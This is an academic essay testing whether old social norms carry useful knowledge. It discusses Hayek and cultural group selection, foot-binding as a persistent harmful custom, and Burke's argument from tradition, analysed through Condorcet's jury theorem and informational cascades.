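The economist Viktor Vanberg raised a well-known objection to Hayek in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986). He starts with the rules that every market depends on, which either private disapproval or the state has to enforce. Vanberg argues that such a rule can be good for a group even though each member would do better by breaking it while everyone else obeys. If people copy whoever is doing well, they will copy the cheats, and the rule will disappear from the group it was helping.

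Suppose honest dealing draws buyers to a town from miles around, and all the town's merchants share in the extra trade, including those who cheat. Let *p* be the fraction of merchants who are honest, *b* the extra income each merchant would have if all of them were honest, and *c* the profit an honest merchant gives up by not cheating. On top of some basic income, a cheat earns *bp* and an honest merchant earns *bp* − *c*. If merchants take on apprentices in proportion to their income, and the apprentices trade as their masters did, the honest fraction falls in every town because cheats always earn *c* more.

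It can still rise in the region as a whole, because honest towns are richer and train more apprentices. For towns of equal size, this happens when

F > *c* / *b*,

where F measures how much the towns differ. It is 0 if every town has the same fraction of honest merchants, and 1 if each town is either entirely honest or entirely dishonest. (In symbols, F is the variance of *p* between towns, divided by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average of *p*.) With a basic income of 10, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, F has to be above 0.2. The table shows two pairs of towns, each with an honest fraction of 50 percent overall.

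| Honest merchants at the start | F | In each town after one round | In both towns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 58.1% and 37.9% | 48.3% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.64 | 89.3% and 9.1% | 54.6% |

Honesty becomes more common across the second pair of towns even though it becomes less common within each town. This can't last, because as the honest town comes to make up most of the region, there is less difference between towns for selection to act on, while cheating stays profitable within each. Vanberg's objection therefore succeeds in the end unless something keeps the towns different or makes cheating less profitable.

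The objection does not apply to every norm. A merchant who invents his own pound will confuse his customers and lose them, so shared weights and measures need little enforcement. Most rules of a language need little enforcement for the same reason. Hayek's theory explains norms like these more easily than it explains honesty, promise-keeping and respect for property, which his market order also requires.

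### Conformity, punishment and imitation

Hayek gives part of a reply in the 1978 lecture, where he doubts that any moral rule could last unless people excluded regular offenders from "decent company". When he wrote, most biologists had given up on group selection, but later research on human cooperation has been more favorable to his theory. Perote-Peña (2025), in *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*, reviews this research and finds the theory almost prophetic.

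Biologists had good reason for their doubts. For genes, F is usually small, because people marry into neighboring groups and victors absorb the people they defeat. In *cultural group selection*, norms spread because the groups that hold them grow, last longer or attract imitators. Culture can keep groups distinct even when people move between them, mainly through conformity, the tendency to do what most people nearby are doing. An apprentice who moves from the dishonest town to the honest one will probably pick up its habits. Conformity can also widen a small difference, so that a town that is 60 percent honest becomes 90 percent honest while one that is 40 percent honest becomes less so.

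Punishment changes *c*. If cheats can expect to lose more through fines, gossip and lost custom than they gain, they do better by being honest. Perote-Peña cites experiments by Fehr and Gächter in which people contribute money to a common pool, and many of them pay to punish those who hold back. But punishing is also a burden, so people are tempted to leave it to others, which creates a second free-rider problem. Perote-Peña answers that punishment can sustain itself once enough people share the burden. To explain how a group first gets that many punishers, the models again need some form of selection between groups, with conformity to keep the groups different.

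This reply creates a difficulty for premise 1. Perote-Peña notes Boyd and Richerson's result that, once enough people punish violations, they can keep *any* norm in place, however arbitrary. Many people enforced the burning of heretics, for example. A norm may therefore last for centuries because breaking it is dangerous, even if it contains no information about how people can live together. Punishment can explain why groups keep their different norms, but only competition between the groups could then favor the useful norms.

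Groups can compete without destroying one another. People may move to a flourishing town or copy its customs, which can spread those customs much faster than waiting for a rival town to die out. Since copiers seldom know which custom brought the success, they are likely to take several at once, much as Hayek's newcomers had to accept every rule. Useless rules can therefore spread alongside useful ones, so it is risky to infer from a group's success that any one of its norms was helping.

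Steele complained in 1987 that Hayek never made clear how one group displaces another, and preferred a theory in which individuals choose useful practices for themselves. Perote-Peña replies that Hayek allowed for imitation, influential individuals, war and differences in reproduction, as current models do. He adds that a norm spread by these means may benefit everyone in the group, only its elite, only those who punish violators, or nobody. This is a reasonable description of history, but it makes the theory much less informative, because we can then infer little about what a norm does from the fact that it spread.

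The evidence that Perote-Peña reviews is strongest for the separate parts of the mechanism. People conform, and many will punish others at their own expense. There is also anthropological evidence that war and the replacement of one group by another mattered among hunter-gatherers. It is much harder to establish whether these parts together produced a particular norm, such as keeping promises to strangers, and Hayek's successors still depend a good deal on conjectural history for that step.

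### The conditions for selection to work

In a later article, *Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought*, Vanberg (1994) complains that Hayek's phrase "the survival of the successful" is a tautology unless success means something other than survival. He draws a comparison with a tennis tournament. Anyone who knows the rules of tennis can say roughly what skills the winners will have, but someone who knew only that there was a tournament could predict almost nothing. Hayek never spelled out the rules of the contest between norms. The discussion so far suggests that at least four conditions must hold before the winning norms are likely to contain useful information.

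Selection requires variation between groups. If everyone follows the same norm, nobody can see how a different one would have turned out. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory work on culture, reports that improvements build up more readily in groups that are large or only partly connected. Variation also requires some tolerance of rule-breakers, which is awkward for Hayek because the exclusion that deters a cheat will also deter the first person to lend at interest. His solution is that innovators can earn enough trust to get away with one odd practice by scrupulously keeping most of the other rules, but this gives little help to people whom the existing rules already put at the bottom.

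People must also pass norms on faithfully enough for small improvements to accumulate. The review finds that teaching and language help with this. But transmission can fail, as it did when people took maize across the Atlantic without the method of preparing it. Moral norms are probably easier to garble than recipes, because a phrase like "be honest" can survive for a thousand years while each generation changes its mind about which lies count.

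Selection can also store knowledge in a norm only if the norm affects how well the group does. Whether merchants keep their word can decide whether a town grows. But people's views on whether an animal's pain matters have probably seldom made much difference to a group's size or wealth, so selection would have had little effect on those views. An old norm on such a question may simply be the one people happened to start with, and an assembly that set it aside would lose little knowledge that selection had stored.

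Finally, the process needs time, and its results remain useful only if conditions stay similar enough. In the more favorable pair of towns, honesty gained less than five percentage points in a round. If a round lasts about twenty-five years, one generation of merchants, even a norm with large benefits needs a century or more to become general. Promise-keeping and the care of aging parents are old enough to have gone through many such rounds, but concern for the environment is too recent, having entered common morality within about a generation by Ord's account. It may be an excellent norm, but no society has yet had time to grow or decline because of it, so its defenders have to rely on arguments.

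## Whether norms that survive are good norms

According to premise 5, what helps a norm or its group last is close to what is worth wanting. But a norm can be good in three ways. It can help the group last, improve its members' lives, or be morally right, which also depends on how the norm treats outsiders and shares burdens among members.

Honest dealing may be good in all three ways, but many norms are not. In 1835 the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, kept to an old law against killing when Māori invaders landed, and the invaders killed or enslaved most of them. The law had probably made the islanders' lives safer for centuries, and many people would call it right, but it did not help the group survive. Distrust of strangers, by contrast, can help a group survive without being right. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that early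 human groups often gained by refusing outsiders equal standing, so some bigoted norms may be adaptations.

Selection can even leave a whole population worse off. *Social Evolution*, by the philosophers Gaus and Thrasher (2012), gives a standard example from game theory in which animals compete for territory. "Hawks" fight until injury stops them or the opponent retreats, while "Doves" only put on a display. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 10 and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves average 5 each, and two Hawks lose 5 each. If *h* is the share of Hawks, a Hawk can expect 10 − 15*h* and a Dove 5 − 5*h*. In a population of Doves everyone averages 5, but a lone Hawk would get 10, so Hawks multiply until they make up half the population. This mixture is stable, but both types now average 2.5, half of what the Doves had at the start.

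### Foot-binding

Chinese women bound girls' feet for about a thousand years. When a girl was between six and eight years old, they bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole toward the heel and kept the foot in a tight bandage day and night, until it was pointed and about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and perhaps one girl in ten died. The others grew up crippled and largely housebound. In 1835 between 50 and 80 percent of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place.

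The political theorist Gerry Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, thinks footbinding began as a way for emperors and other very rich men to keep their many consorts from running away or taking lovers. Families who hoped to place a daughter at court copied it, and the families just below copied them, until an ordinary family could not marry a daughter properly without it. By then it served almost no one, since a man with one wife had little trouble guarding her, and the couple would have been better off if she could walk and work. But parents who left their daughter's feet unbound risked her chance of marrying.

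Mackie compares this to an audience in which the tallest people, in the front row, stand up to see better. Everyone behind them has to stand as well, and sees no more than before. If the tall people later leave, the rest keep standing, because anyone who sits down alone sees nothing.

Nobody surveyed Chinese parents at the time, but Mackie applies the same analysis to female genital cutting, which was covered by a small survey of university students in Somalia in 1980. Of the 70 women and 40 men surveyed, 60 percent of the women and 58 percent of the men thought the practice should end. Yet 66 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men planned to have their own daughters cut.

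A norm of this kind can therefore be stable without benefiting anyone. Nobody has to go out of their way to punish violators, because parents enforce the norm when they choose wives for their sons. Competition between groups did not remove footbinding either. The Manchus, who did not bind feet, conquered China in the seventeenth century, but their bans of 1665 and 1847 both failed.

Many Chinese also believed that footbinding was good for a girl's health and fertility. A family could test this only by risking her marriage, and where nearly all women had bound feet, it had few unbound women to compare them with. Mackie calls this a belief trap, in which people don't test a belief because doing so seems too risky. So if norms preserve information, footbinding also preserved an error that people had reason not to investigate.

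Footbinding ended quickly. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Mackie explains the effect with two curves. Let *x* be the share of families in a marriage market who leave their daughters' feet natural. Suppose, with invented numbers, that binding is worth 2*x* to a family, because bound feet stand out more as they become rarer. Natural feet are worth 10*x* − 2, which rises with *x* because more families will accept a daughter with natural feet. The societies also campaigned against binding. Suppose this lowers the value of binding by half a point and raises the value of natural feet by the same amount.

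| Families leaving feet natural | Binding, before campaign | Natural feet, before campaign | Binding, after campaign | Natural feet, after campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 100% | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

Before the campaign, a family that stops binding feet alone sees its payoff fall from 0 to −2. If a fifth of families stop together, they do no worse than when everyone was binding, though each could still gain 0.4 by going back to binding. A public pledge deters them from doing so, because breaking it would disgrace the family. Once more than a quarter of families have stopped, natural feet are the better choice for everyone. The campaign lowers this tipping point to 12.5 percent, and the fifth who have pledged are past it. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with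 bound feet was 99 percent in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

Hayek could have welcomed the societies, which were voluntary and succeeded where an empire had failed. But their members had to agree on the result they wanted and plan how to reach it, because families who each acted sensibly on what they knew would have kept the custom going.

The anthropologist Hill Gates, whose work Mackie discusses in a footnote, offers a rival explanation. Gates found that foot-binding was more common where girls could do useful work sitting down, such as making cloth at home, and that it declined as factory goods replaced what they made. The people Gates surveyed hardly ever recalled hearing propaganda against it. Mackie thinks the two accounts are compatible. If Gates is right about most of the countryside, households did gain something from binding, and an unplanned economic change did much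 to end it. Foot-binding would then be weaker evidence that a norm can last without benefiting anyone, but it would still show that a norm can last when it benefits families and harms their daughters.

### The case against evoconservatism

Buchanan and Powell use "evoconservatism" for attempts to defend inherited morals by appeal to evolution. One version relies on the limits of evolved human psychology. The version relevant to premise 5 relies on cultural evolution, and its claim is that a norm that has lasted a long time is probably beneficial.

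Buchanan and Powell reply that bad norms can last for several reasons. Foot-binding persisted because families could not easily act together to end it. Other norms outlive the conditions that made them useful. Herders in lawless country may need a reputation for violence to protect their animals, but their descendants in the American South still answer insults with violence in places that have police. Elites preserve some norms for their own benefit, as when governments of newly independent countries kept criminal justice systems that colonial rulers had designed to protect themselves. People also copy the habits of the famous, which may be harmful.

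Evoconservatives also describe society as a seamless web, in which pulling out one thread may unravel the rest. Buchanan and Powell argue that this conflicts with the claim that selection shaped society. Selection can improve a part only if the part can change without upsetting everything else. If every norm depended on every other, small improvements could never have accumulated. An evolved society probably consists of partly separate modules, with some duplication between them.

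This is a good argument against a completely seamless web, but it does not show that any particular norm is safe to remove, because an evolved society could still depend heavily on a few norms. Buchanan and Powell grant much of this. They suggest that some pointless rules may resemble parade-ground drill, which has no use in battle but trains soldiers to obey. They also suggest that the stigma on unmarried mothers, though harsh, might benefit women overall in a society that gives such mothers no support. So they favor contained experiments, as when a few jurisdictions allowed same-sex marriage first and the predicted damage to marriage did not appear. The philosopher Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, thinks they still concede too much to evolutionary conservatives.

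### Hanson's challenge to Hayek

In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek treats the spread of socialism as a mistake, a revival of instincts from life in small bands combined with too much faith in reason. Robin Hanson, in *More Fatal Conceits*, asks how Hayek could know this. Cultural evolution produced markets, but Hayek admits that it also led many simpler societies to prevent them and many governments of later civilizations to hinder them. It seems to have produced the modern interest in socialism as well. So why not conclude that societies are drifting toward the most adaptive amount of capitalism?

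A follower of Hayek could answer that a newly popular norm has not yet survived selection. It is only a variation, which is tested later, when the societies that adopted it prosper or decline. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, three years after *The Fatal Conceit* appeared, fits this answer. But Hayek was unwilling to wait for the result, and he was right, because so many lives were at stake. He therefore needed a way to judge socialism in advance, which the history of selection could not provide.

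Hanson thinks Hayek relied on economic theory and on evidence that capitalist places and periods have had unusual wealth and growth. These gave Hayek reason to expect that a large enough move away from markets would bring down civilization and kill many people. That would be bad mainly because people would suffer, and only secondarily because cultural evolution had gone wrong.

The diagnosis seems right, and it fits Hayek's remark that economic analysis has to show how a given rule helps. But if theory and evidence can show that an evolved trend is a mistake, they might also show that an evolved tradition is one. Hayek accepted this in at least one large area of life. He wrote that new factual knowledge had removed some of the foundation of traditional sexual morality, and he expected it to change substantially.

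Hanson also complains that Hayek never explains why modern people are especially easy to mislead about morals. Hanson attributes this to cultural drift, which is change in norms that selection no longer constrains.

### Whether spontaneity counts in a norm's favor

In 2009 the lawyer Timothy Sandefur argued in Cato Unbound that the idea of spontaneous order can describe how rules arise but gives no basis for deciding which rules to keep. A company's new policy looks designed to people inside the company, but looks like one of many experiments when viewed across the whole economy. Likewise, a government's sweeping reform is part of the larger process by which societies try things out. Sandefur compares this to natural selection, which gives a lion no basis for deciding whether to eat a particular antelope, since evolution continues either way.

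The legal scholar John Hasnas replied that the distinction between constructed and spontaneous orders is clear enough, because only a constructed order has a designated final decision maker. This answers Sandefur's point about description, but it doesn't show that rules without a final decision maker are better. Hasnas agreed that spontaneous orders will always contain a good deal of injustice.

Hayek's method for finding unjust rules was *immanent criticism*, judging one inherited rule by others that people accept for the time being. Sandefur objects that consistency is a poor substitute for justice. American judges before the Civil War often dealt with inconsistencies in the law of slavery by declaring slaves a special case or by treating them more consistently as property, which made the law more coherent but did nothing for the slaves.

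The economist Daniel Klein defended Hayek in *Liberty between the Lines in a Modernist Age* (2009) by reading him as a liberal who wrote partly in code. Klein says that Hayek often used "spontaneous" to mean "freer", and that his real standard was a presumption in favor of liberty that allows exceptions. This reading is plausible, but it judges a norm by how much coercion it involves rather than by how it arose. Foot-binding arose without a designer, but by Klein's standard it was a bad norm for as long as it lasted, because adults forced it on small children.

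Sandefur, in *The Light "Between the Lines" Is Doing All the Work*, replied by imagining walled communities that live by different rules, including some that beat children or flog sailors. Competition might eventually favor the better rules, but only if people can leave. Requiring every community to let them leave means adopting a universal principle that did not come from the competition.

In his last reply in Cato Unbound, Klein said that the principle came from Sandefur, who carries traditions of his own. A critic can stand partly outside one system while remaining inside a larger one. Klein is probably right about where critics get their ideas. The societies against foot-binding, for example, appealed to Chinese culture as well as to other countries. But coming from a tradition doesn't justify an idea, since defenders of slavery also had traditions to draw on. Klein also conceded that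 constructed orders are not always bad and spontaneous ones are not always good, and claimed only that freer arrangements are mostly better.

### Rules that their followers can endorse

The philosopher Gerald Gaus tried to keep Hayek's account of how morals arise and add a test of whether they are good. In *The Evolution, Evaluation, and Reform of Social Morality* (2013), he accepts that evolution can indicate that a morality is adequate, but holds that people can still rationally evaluate a morality that evolved.

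Costa (2017), in *Context Dependence in Gaus's Evolutionary Account of Public Reason*, sets out the test. A rule is eligible only if every member of society has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. In symbols, rule *r* must satisfy

V*ᵢ*(*r*) > V*ᵢ*(no rule) for every person *i*,

where V*ᵢ* is the value of each arrangement by that person's own standards. Gaus imagines these people much as they are, though unable to lie about their preferences. Several rules usually pass, and social evolution then settles on one of them without anyone choosing it. In *Why the Conventionalist Needs the Social Contract (and Vice Versa)* (2013), he argues that this kind of justification allows a mere convention to count as genuinely moral.

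Foot-binding would fail Gaus's test if the people concerned knew its effects, since almost everyone would prefer to have no rule about feet. A rule that only daughters must nurse aging parents might pass. A daughter might much prefer to share the work with her brothers, but if the alternative to the rule is that nobody helps and her mother dies alone, she may have reason to accept it. Men's greater power could then explain why society settled on this rule instead of a fairer one. The test is a minimum standard, and a rule can meet it while still being quite unfair.

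What people accept also depends on the alternatives they know about. In an experiment that Costa describes, one player proposed how to split some money and another could refuse, leaving both with nothing. When the proposer could have offered an even split, 44 percent of responders refused a split of 80 to 20. When the only other offer available would have left the proposer with nothing, 9 percent refused the 80 to 20 split. A woman who has never seen unbound feet may accept foot-binding for a similar reason, so her acceptance is not strong evidence that the norm is good for her.

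Costa's own criticism is that the experiments Gaus relies on, in which people follow rules and pay to punish violators, depend on conditions, such as anonymity, that differ from those of ordinary life. This casts doubt on how reliably people will follow a justified rule, but not on the test for whether a rule is justified.

### How much weight survival deserves

A defender of tradition can accept all this and still argue that the judgment of a few reasoners has done no better. Hanson writes that the usual styles of rational analysis have been "quite inadequate" for changing morals while keeping them adaptive. But that claim is about whether a society lasts, and a reform can make a society less likely to last and still be right. On moral questions the reasoners' record is mixed, so their judgment can't settle whether a norm is good any more than the norm's age can. Educated people helped to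 end foot-binding, but in the early twentieth century educated people also persuaded many others that compulsory sterilization was a duty.

Buchanan and Powell deny that a norm's survival is even prima facie evidence of a useful function. That goes too far as a general rule. What matters is how much more often good norms survive than bad ones:

odds that a norm is good, after learning that it survived = odds before × (share of good norms that survive ÷ share of bad norms that survive).

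Suppose a new norm is equally likely to be good or bad. If 60 percent of good norms and 5 percent of bad ones last three centuries, a norm that has lasted that long has about a 92 percent chance of being good. If 40 percent of bad norms last that long, the chance is only 60 percent. Nobody knows the true percentages, but they surely differ from one kind of norm to another.

A norm's survival deserves the most weight as evidence that the norm is good when people can drop it on their own, soon see what happens, and bear most of the consequences themselves. Customs about when to plant or how to store food often meet these conditions. Survival deserves moderate weight for norms such as helping a neighbor whose barn has burned down, if villages with different customs exist side by side and people can move between them. Even here, someone who understands how the norm works and can show that it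 does harm has better evidence than its age.

When no one can abandon a convention on their own, its survival is little evidence that it is better than the alternatives. A town may benefit from standard weights, but the age of the pound is no reason to prefer it to the kilogram. When the people a norm burdens have little power, as with the duty of daughters to nurse their parents, it can last because it benefits someone else. Its survival is then weak evidence that it is good for those people.

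The survival of a norm about outsiders, slaves or animals is almost no evidence that the norm is right. A group can prosper by treating them badly, and their suffering need not weaken it in competition with other groups.

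## Burke on tradition as the pooled judgment of many generations

If every generation that kept a norm also judged it, the norm's age shows how many people found it acceptable. That might be another reason to trust an old norm, and it doesn't depend on which groups survived. This argument is usually attributed to Burke. He made something like it in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, but combined it with other defenses of tradition that have little to do with knowledge.

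### Prejudice, prescription and partnership

In much of *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Burke attacks Richard Price, a minister who had praised the Revolution in a London sermon in November 1789. Price was thankful to have lived to see people understand their rights better than ever. Burke answered that the English had made no discoveries in morality and did not expect any. If that were literally true, neither a long reflection nor Hayek's undesigned process could discover anything new about morality. Burke's other arguments don't need such a strong claim.

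Burke used *prejudice* to mean an opinion or feeling that people absorb before they reason about it, such as respect for parents. He thought that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He also thought that someone who discovers the reason behind a prejudice should keep the prejudice, because it moves people to act and is ready in an emergency. A woman who grew up feeling that she must keep her word will probably keep it when doing so becomes hard, while someone who knows only the argument for promises may start looking for exceptions.

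Burke also explains that one lifetime of experience is too little because the effects of laws and customs can take a long time to appear. A measure that does harm at first may turn out to be excellent, and a plausible scheme that begins well may end in disaster. He therefore treats government as an experimental science, and would sooner consult a farmer or a physician than a professor of metaphysics.

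*Prescription* is a legal doctrine under which long possession gives a good title, regardless of how the owner's ancestors got the property. Burke used it to defend the French church's lands against confiscation. He extended it to governments, writing that long usage "mellows into legality" even those that began in violence. Prescription protects people who have built their lives around an arrangement, but it doesn't imply that the arrangement is wise, since a family doesn't learn anything about justice by keeping stolen land for three centuries.

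Burke's best-known image is of society as a partnership. People may dissolve a partnership to trade pepper or coffee when they like, but the state has ends that take many generations to achieve, so its partners include the dead and the unborn. The living are like tenants for life, who may use an estate but may not ruin it. This is an argument about duty, and advocates of the long reflection could accept it, since it gives people a reason to avoid irreversible steps that would harm later generations.

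This view of tradition allows for reform. Burke thought a state needs reform in order to last, but that reformers should leave the sound parts alone. In 1689 Parliament passed over James II's infant son and gave the crown to James's Protestant daughter Mary and her husband William, but it kept the hereditary principle. Burke wanted reformers to work slowly, so that they could watch the effect of each step before taking the next, and he wrote that good reform needs "more minds than one age can furnish".

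In the same passage he says that every plan he had seen benefited from the comments of people much less able than its author. He also thought the ancient Romans were sensible to send commissioners abroad to study the best republics before remodeling their laws. These remarks support deliberation at least as much as they support tradition.

Ferejohn (2010) doubts that Burke's position is obviously an argument from many minds. This doubt is reasonable, because prescription and partnership would give people reasons to respect a tradition even if their ancestors had known very little. But the passage about the bank and capital of ages makes a claim about knowledge, and it is the part of Burke that bears on premise 1, that old norms store information.

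### The argument from many minds

The legal scholars Vermeule (2007), in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason*, and Sunstein (2008), in *Due Process Traditionalism*, both ask whether American judges should defer to tradition. They put Burke's claim in a precise form by borrowing a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them right. Each of *n* people is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. For odd *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

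P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this chance approaches certainty as *n* grows.

Suppose each person is right with probability *p* = 2/3. In a group of three, all are right with probability 8/27 and exactly two are right with probability 12/27, so the majority is right 74 percent of the time. With 11 people, it is right 88 percent of the time. With 101, it is wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time, because at least 51 people would have to err, and on average only about 34 do.

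The voters need not meet, or even live in the same century. If each person who kept a tradition judged it independently, a critic today is setting one fairly good judgment against a nearly infallible majority. The theorem applies to morals only if moral questions have right answers. Sunstein thinks they can, and anyone who hopes that a long reflection will find the truth about value must think so too.

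It is harder to say what the voters voted for. Sunstein's example is capital punishment, which one person may support because it deters murderers and another because murderers deserve to die. Both have endorsed the practice, but neither has endorsed the other's reason. In the same way, one generation may look after aging parents from piety, the next for the inheritance and the next from affection. Their agreement is some evidence for the practice, perhaps better evidence because their reasons differ, but it supports no general principle that their descendants could apply to a new case. (If circumstances have changed, they may not have answered the same question at all.)

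Condorcet's theorem also works in reverse. If each of 101 people is right with probability only 1/3, the majority is right less than 0.1 percent of the time. Condorcet knew this, and thought that people who do worse than chance must be under the influence of prejudice, a word Burke used for inherited wisdom. In a sixteenth-century town where nearly everyone approved of burning heretics, the majority probably consisted of people whose upbringing had made them worse than chance on that question.

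### When people can see what others chose

Unlike Condorcet's voters, who don't copy one another, people who inherit a tradition can see what earlier people did. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) examine the possible results in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt a practice, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has some private evidence that points the right way with probability *p*, sees all the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, and wants only to choose correctly.

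Let *p* be 2/3 again, and suppose that the practice is good. (If it is bad, the same reasoning applies with the choices reversed.) Anna goes first and follows her evidence. Ben can work out from her choice what her evidence was. If his own agrees with it, he does the same as Anna. If his evidence conflicts with hers, the two cancel out, and he tosses a coin. The probabilities are:

- Both choose rightly: (2/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9.
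- Both choose wrongly: (1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.
- They choose differently: the remaining 2/9.

Suppose that Clara sees both of them adopt the practice. This happens with probability 5/9 if the practice is good and 2/9 if it is bad, so the odds are 5 to 2 in its favor. If her own evidence is unfavorable, it counts 2 to 1 against, which leaves the odds at 5 to 4 in favor. She therefore adopts the practice whatever her evidence. David, who comes next, knows this, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him, in what is called an *informational cascade*.

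If Anna and Ben choose differently, their choices cancel out and Clara starts afresh. The chance *W* that people eventually settle on the wrong choice must therefore satisfy

*W* = 2/9 + (2/9)*W*, which gives *W* = 2/7, or about 29 percent.

For any *p* above one half, the formula is *W* = (2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. The table compares the two models.

| Chance that each person's own evidence is right | One person alone is wrong | The majority of 101 independent people is wrong | People who choose in sequence settle on the wrong choice |
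|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 2% | 37% |
| 67% | 33% | Less than 0.1% | 29% |
| 80% | 20% | Less than 0.1% | 14% |

A cascade with ten thousand followers is thus only slightly more reliable than a single person. With *p* at 2/3, it begins on average after fewer than three people have chosen, and nobody after that adds any information. If undecided people trusted their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a lasting mistake would fall to 20 percent, which is still far worse than Condorcet's result.

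Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider people who can see one another's evidence. Everyone's evidence is then pooled, and enough contrary evidence eventually changes what people do. Traditions often hand down what people did without their reasons. In a convened reflection, people would at least have to give reasons, which should make a cascade less likely. But they could pool only the evidence they can put into words, and premise 2 is that much of it is tacit.

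### Which model a tradition resembles

Burke's description of the English comes close to describing a cascade. He says that they cherish their prejudices "because they are prejudices", and all the more the longer and more widely people have held them. Vermeule calls the resulting problem the Burkean paradox. People who follow a tradition because they trust their ancestors' judgment add no judgment of their own, so the tradition deserves less trust than its age suggests. If nine of ten voters copy the tenth, all ten votes reflect one person's judgment. People who think for themselves add to the common stock of information, even when they do so out of overconfidence. A follower of Burke should therefore value dissenters, even cranks, because they supply much of the independent judgment that a tradition pools.

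Burke does mention thinkers who examine prejudices for hidden wisdom, but he says they "seldom fail" to find it. If they would find some wisdom in almost any prejudice, we learn very little about any particular prejudice from their success.

The best reply, which Sunstein discusses, is that cascades are too fragile to explain traditions that last for centuries. In the model, the odds in favor of the practice stay at 5 to 2 however many people adopt it. One unfavorable piece of evidence, once public, lowers them to 5 to 4. The next person whose own evidence is unfavorable then faces odds of 8 to 5 against the practice and breaks with it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the rapid acceptance of unmarried couples as an example of such a break. If a custom has survived many such shocks, something other than imitation is probably keeping it in place.

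An old norm may have survived because people were punished for breaking it, and punishment can keep even an arbitrary norm in place. Sunstein concedes that people who fear for their reputations may not break a cascade even when they privately know better. So a norm's great age is evidence against pure imitation, but it doesn't tell us whether people kept the norm because they judged it good or because they were afraid.

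The cascade model also leaves out the fact that people usually live with the results of their choices, which favors tradition. Suppose couples in a village may live with the husband's parents or on their own. After a few generations, many families will have tried each arrangement and complained freely about both. Each household adds fresh evidence, and the village's custom begins to resemble the kind of vote Condorcet described. But when a whole town believed that heretics should burn, nobody could observe what happened when heretics were spared, and anyone with doubts had good reason to keep quiet.

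Most traditions probably lie between the two models. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, regard the assumption of independence as indefensible and prove a weaker theorem without it, in which large groups still do better than small ones but remain fallible however large they grow. This seems roughly true of a tradition that people have been free to criticize.

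Even then, the many-minds argument favors tradition only over a smaller number of minds. Vermeule points out that a judge who sets aside precedent can defer to a legislature, which also contains many minds, rather than rely on unaided reason. The long reflection would also involve many minds. Burke's remark about the small private stock of reason is a good argument against a lone philosopher with a new morality, but a much weaker one against the ten billion people MacAskill imagined, who could also study what their ancestors did. But they might not think very hard. Vermeule (2009) warns in *Many-Minds Arguments in Legal Theory* that more minds can mean worse minds, partly because members of a large group are tempted to leave the thinking to others.

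### Paine's objection, and the people nobody asked

In 1689 Parliament promised on behalf of itself and its posterity to obey William and Mary and their successors "for ever". Burke took this to mean that the English had given up any right to choose their kings, if they had ever had one. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no generation owns the generations after it. He argued that the Parliament of 1689 had the right to act only for the people of its own time, and that old laws remain in force only because the living do not repeal them.

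Paine's objection to the promise of 1689 is strong, but it hardly affects the argument from many minds. The living can treat the judgments of the dead as evidence without obeying them, much as a doctor can learn from old case records. The objection also applies to any long reflection whose members mean to settle a question for good, since they would be trying to bind all their descendants, as the Parliament of 1689 did.

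Earlier generations may not be very good judges, though, because they had less experience than later ones. Jeremy Bentham made this point when he called the wisdom of old times "the wisdom of the cradle", a line that Sunstein quotes in *Burkean Minimalism*. People today can also see how earlier decisions turned out. A Burkean could answer that experience accumulates only if somebody preserves it, which is what traditions are for. This is fair, but it supports trusting a tradition in its latest, corrected form rather than its oldest one.

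Tradition also leaves out the judgment of people who had no say in it. Mary Wollstonecraft, in *A Vindication of the Rights of Men* (1790), complained that Burke's reasoning would put slavery on a permanent foundation. Sunstein similarly argues that nobody can defend slavery by counting the people who lived under it. Burkeans usually reply that each generation could have reformed the practice, and so endorsed it by keeping it. But only a few percent of the British population could vote in Burke's time, and the people enslaved in the colonies, who showed their judgment of slavery by running away and rebelling, had no say.

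Excluding people also makes the remaining judgments less reliable, because people in similar positions tend to make similar mistakes. Vermeule cites an example by the political scientist Krishna Ladha. Three experts are each right 80 percent of the time, so their majority is sometimes wrong. Suppose two more people join them who are each right only 30 percent of the time but tend to be right when the experts are wrong. On average, three of the five are right (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 3). If their errors offset one another so that exactly three are right every time, the majority is never wrong. The example is contrived, but it shows that consulting women and slaves could have improved a society's judgment even if they had been as ignorant as their masters supposed.

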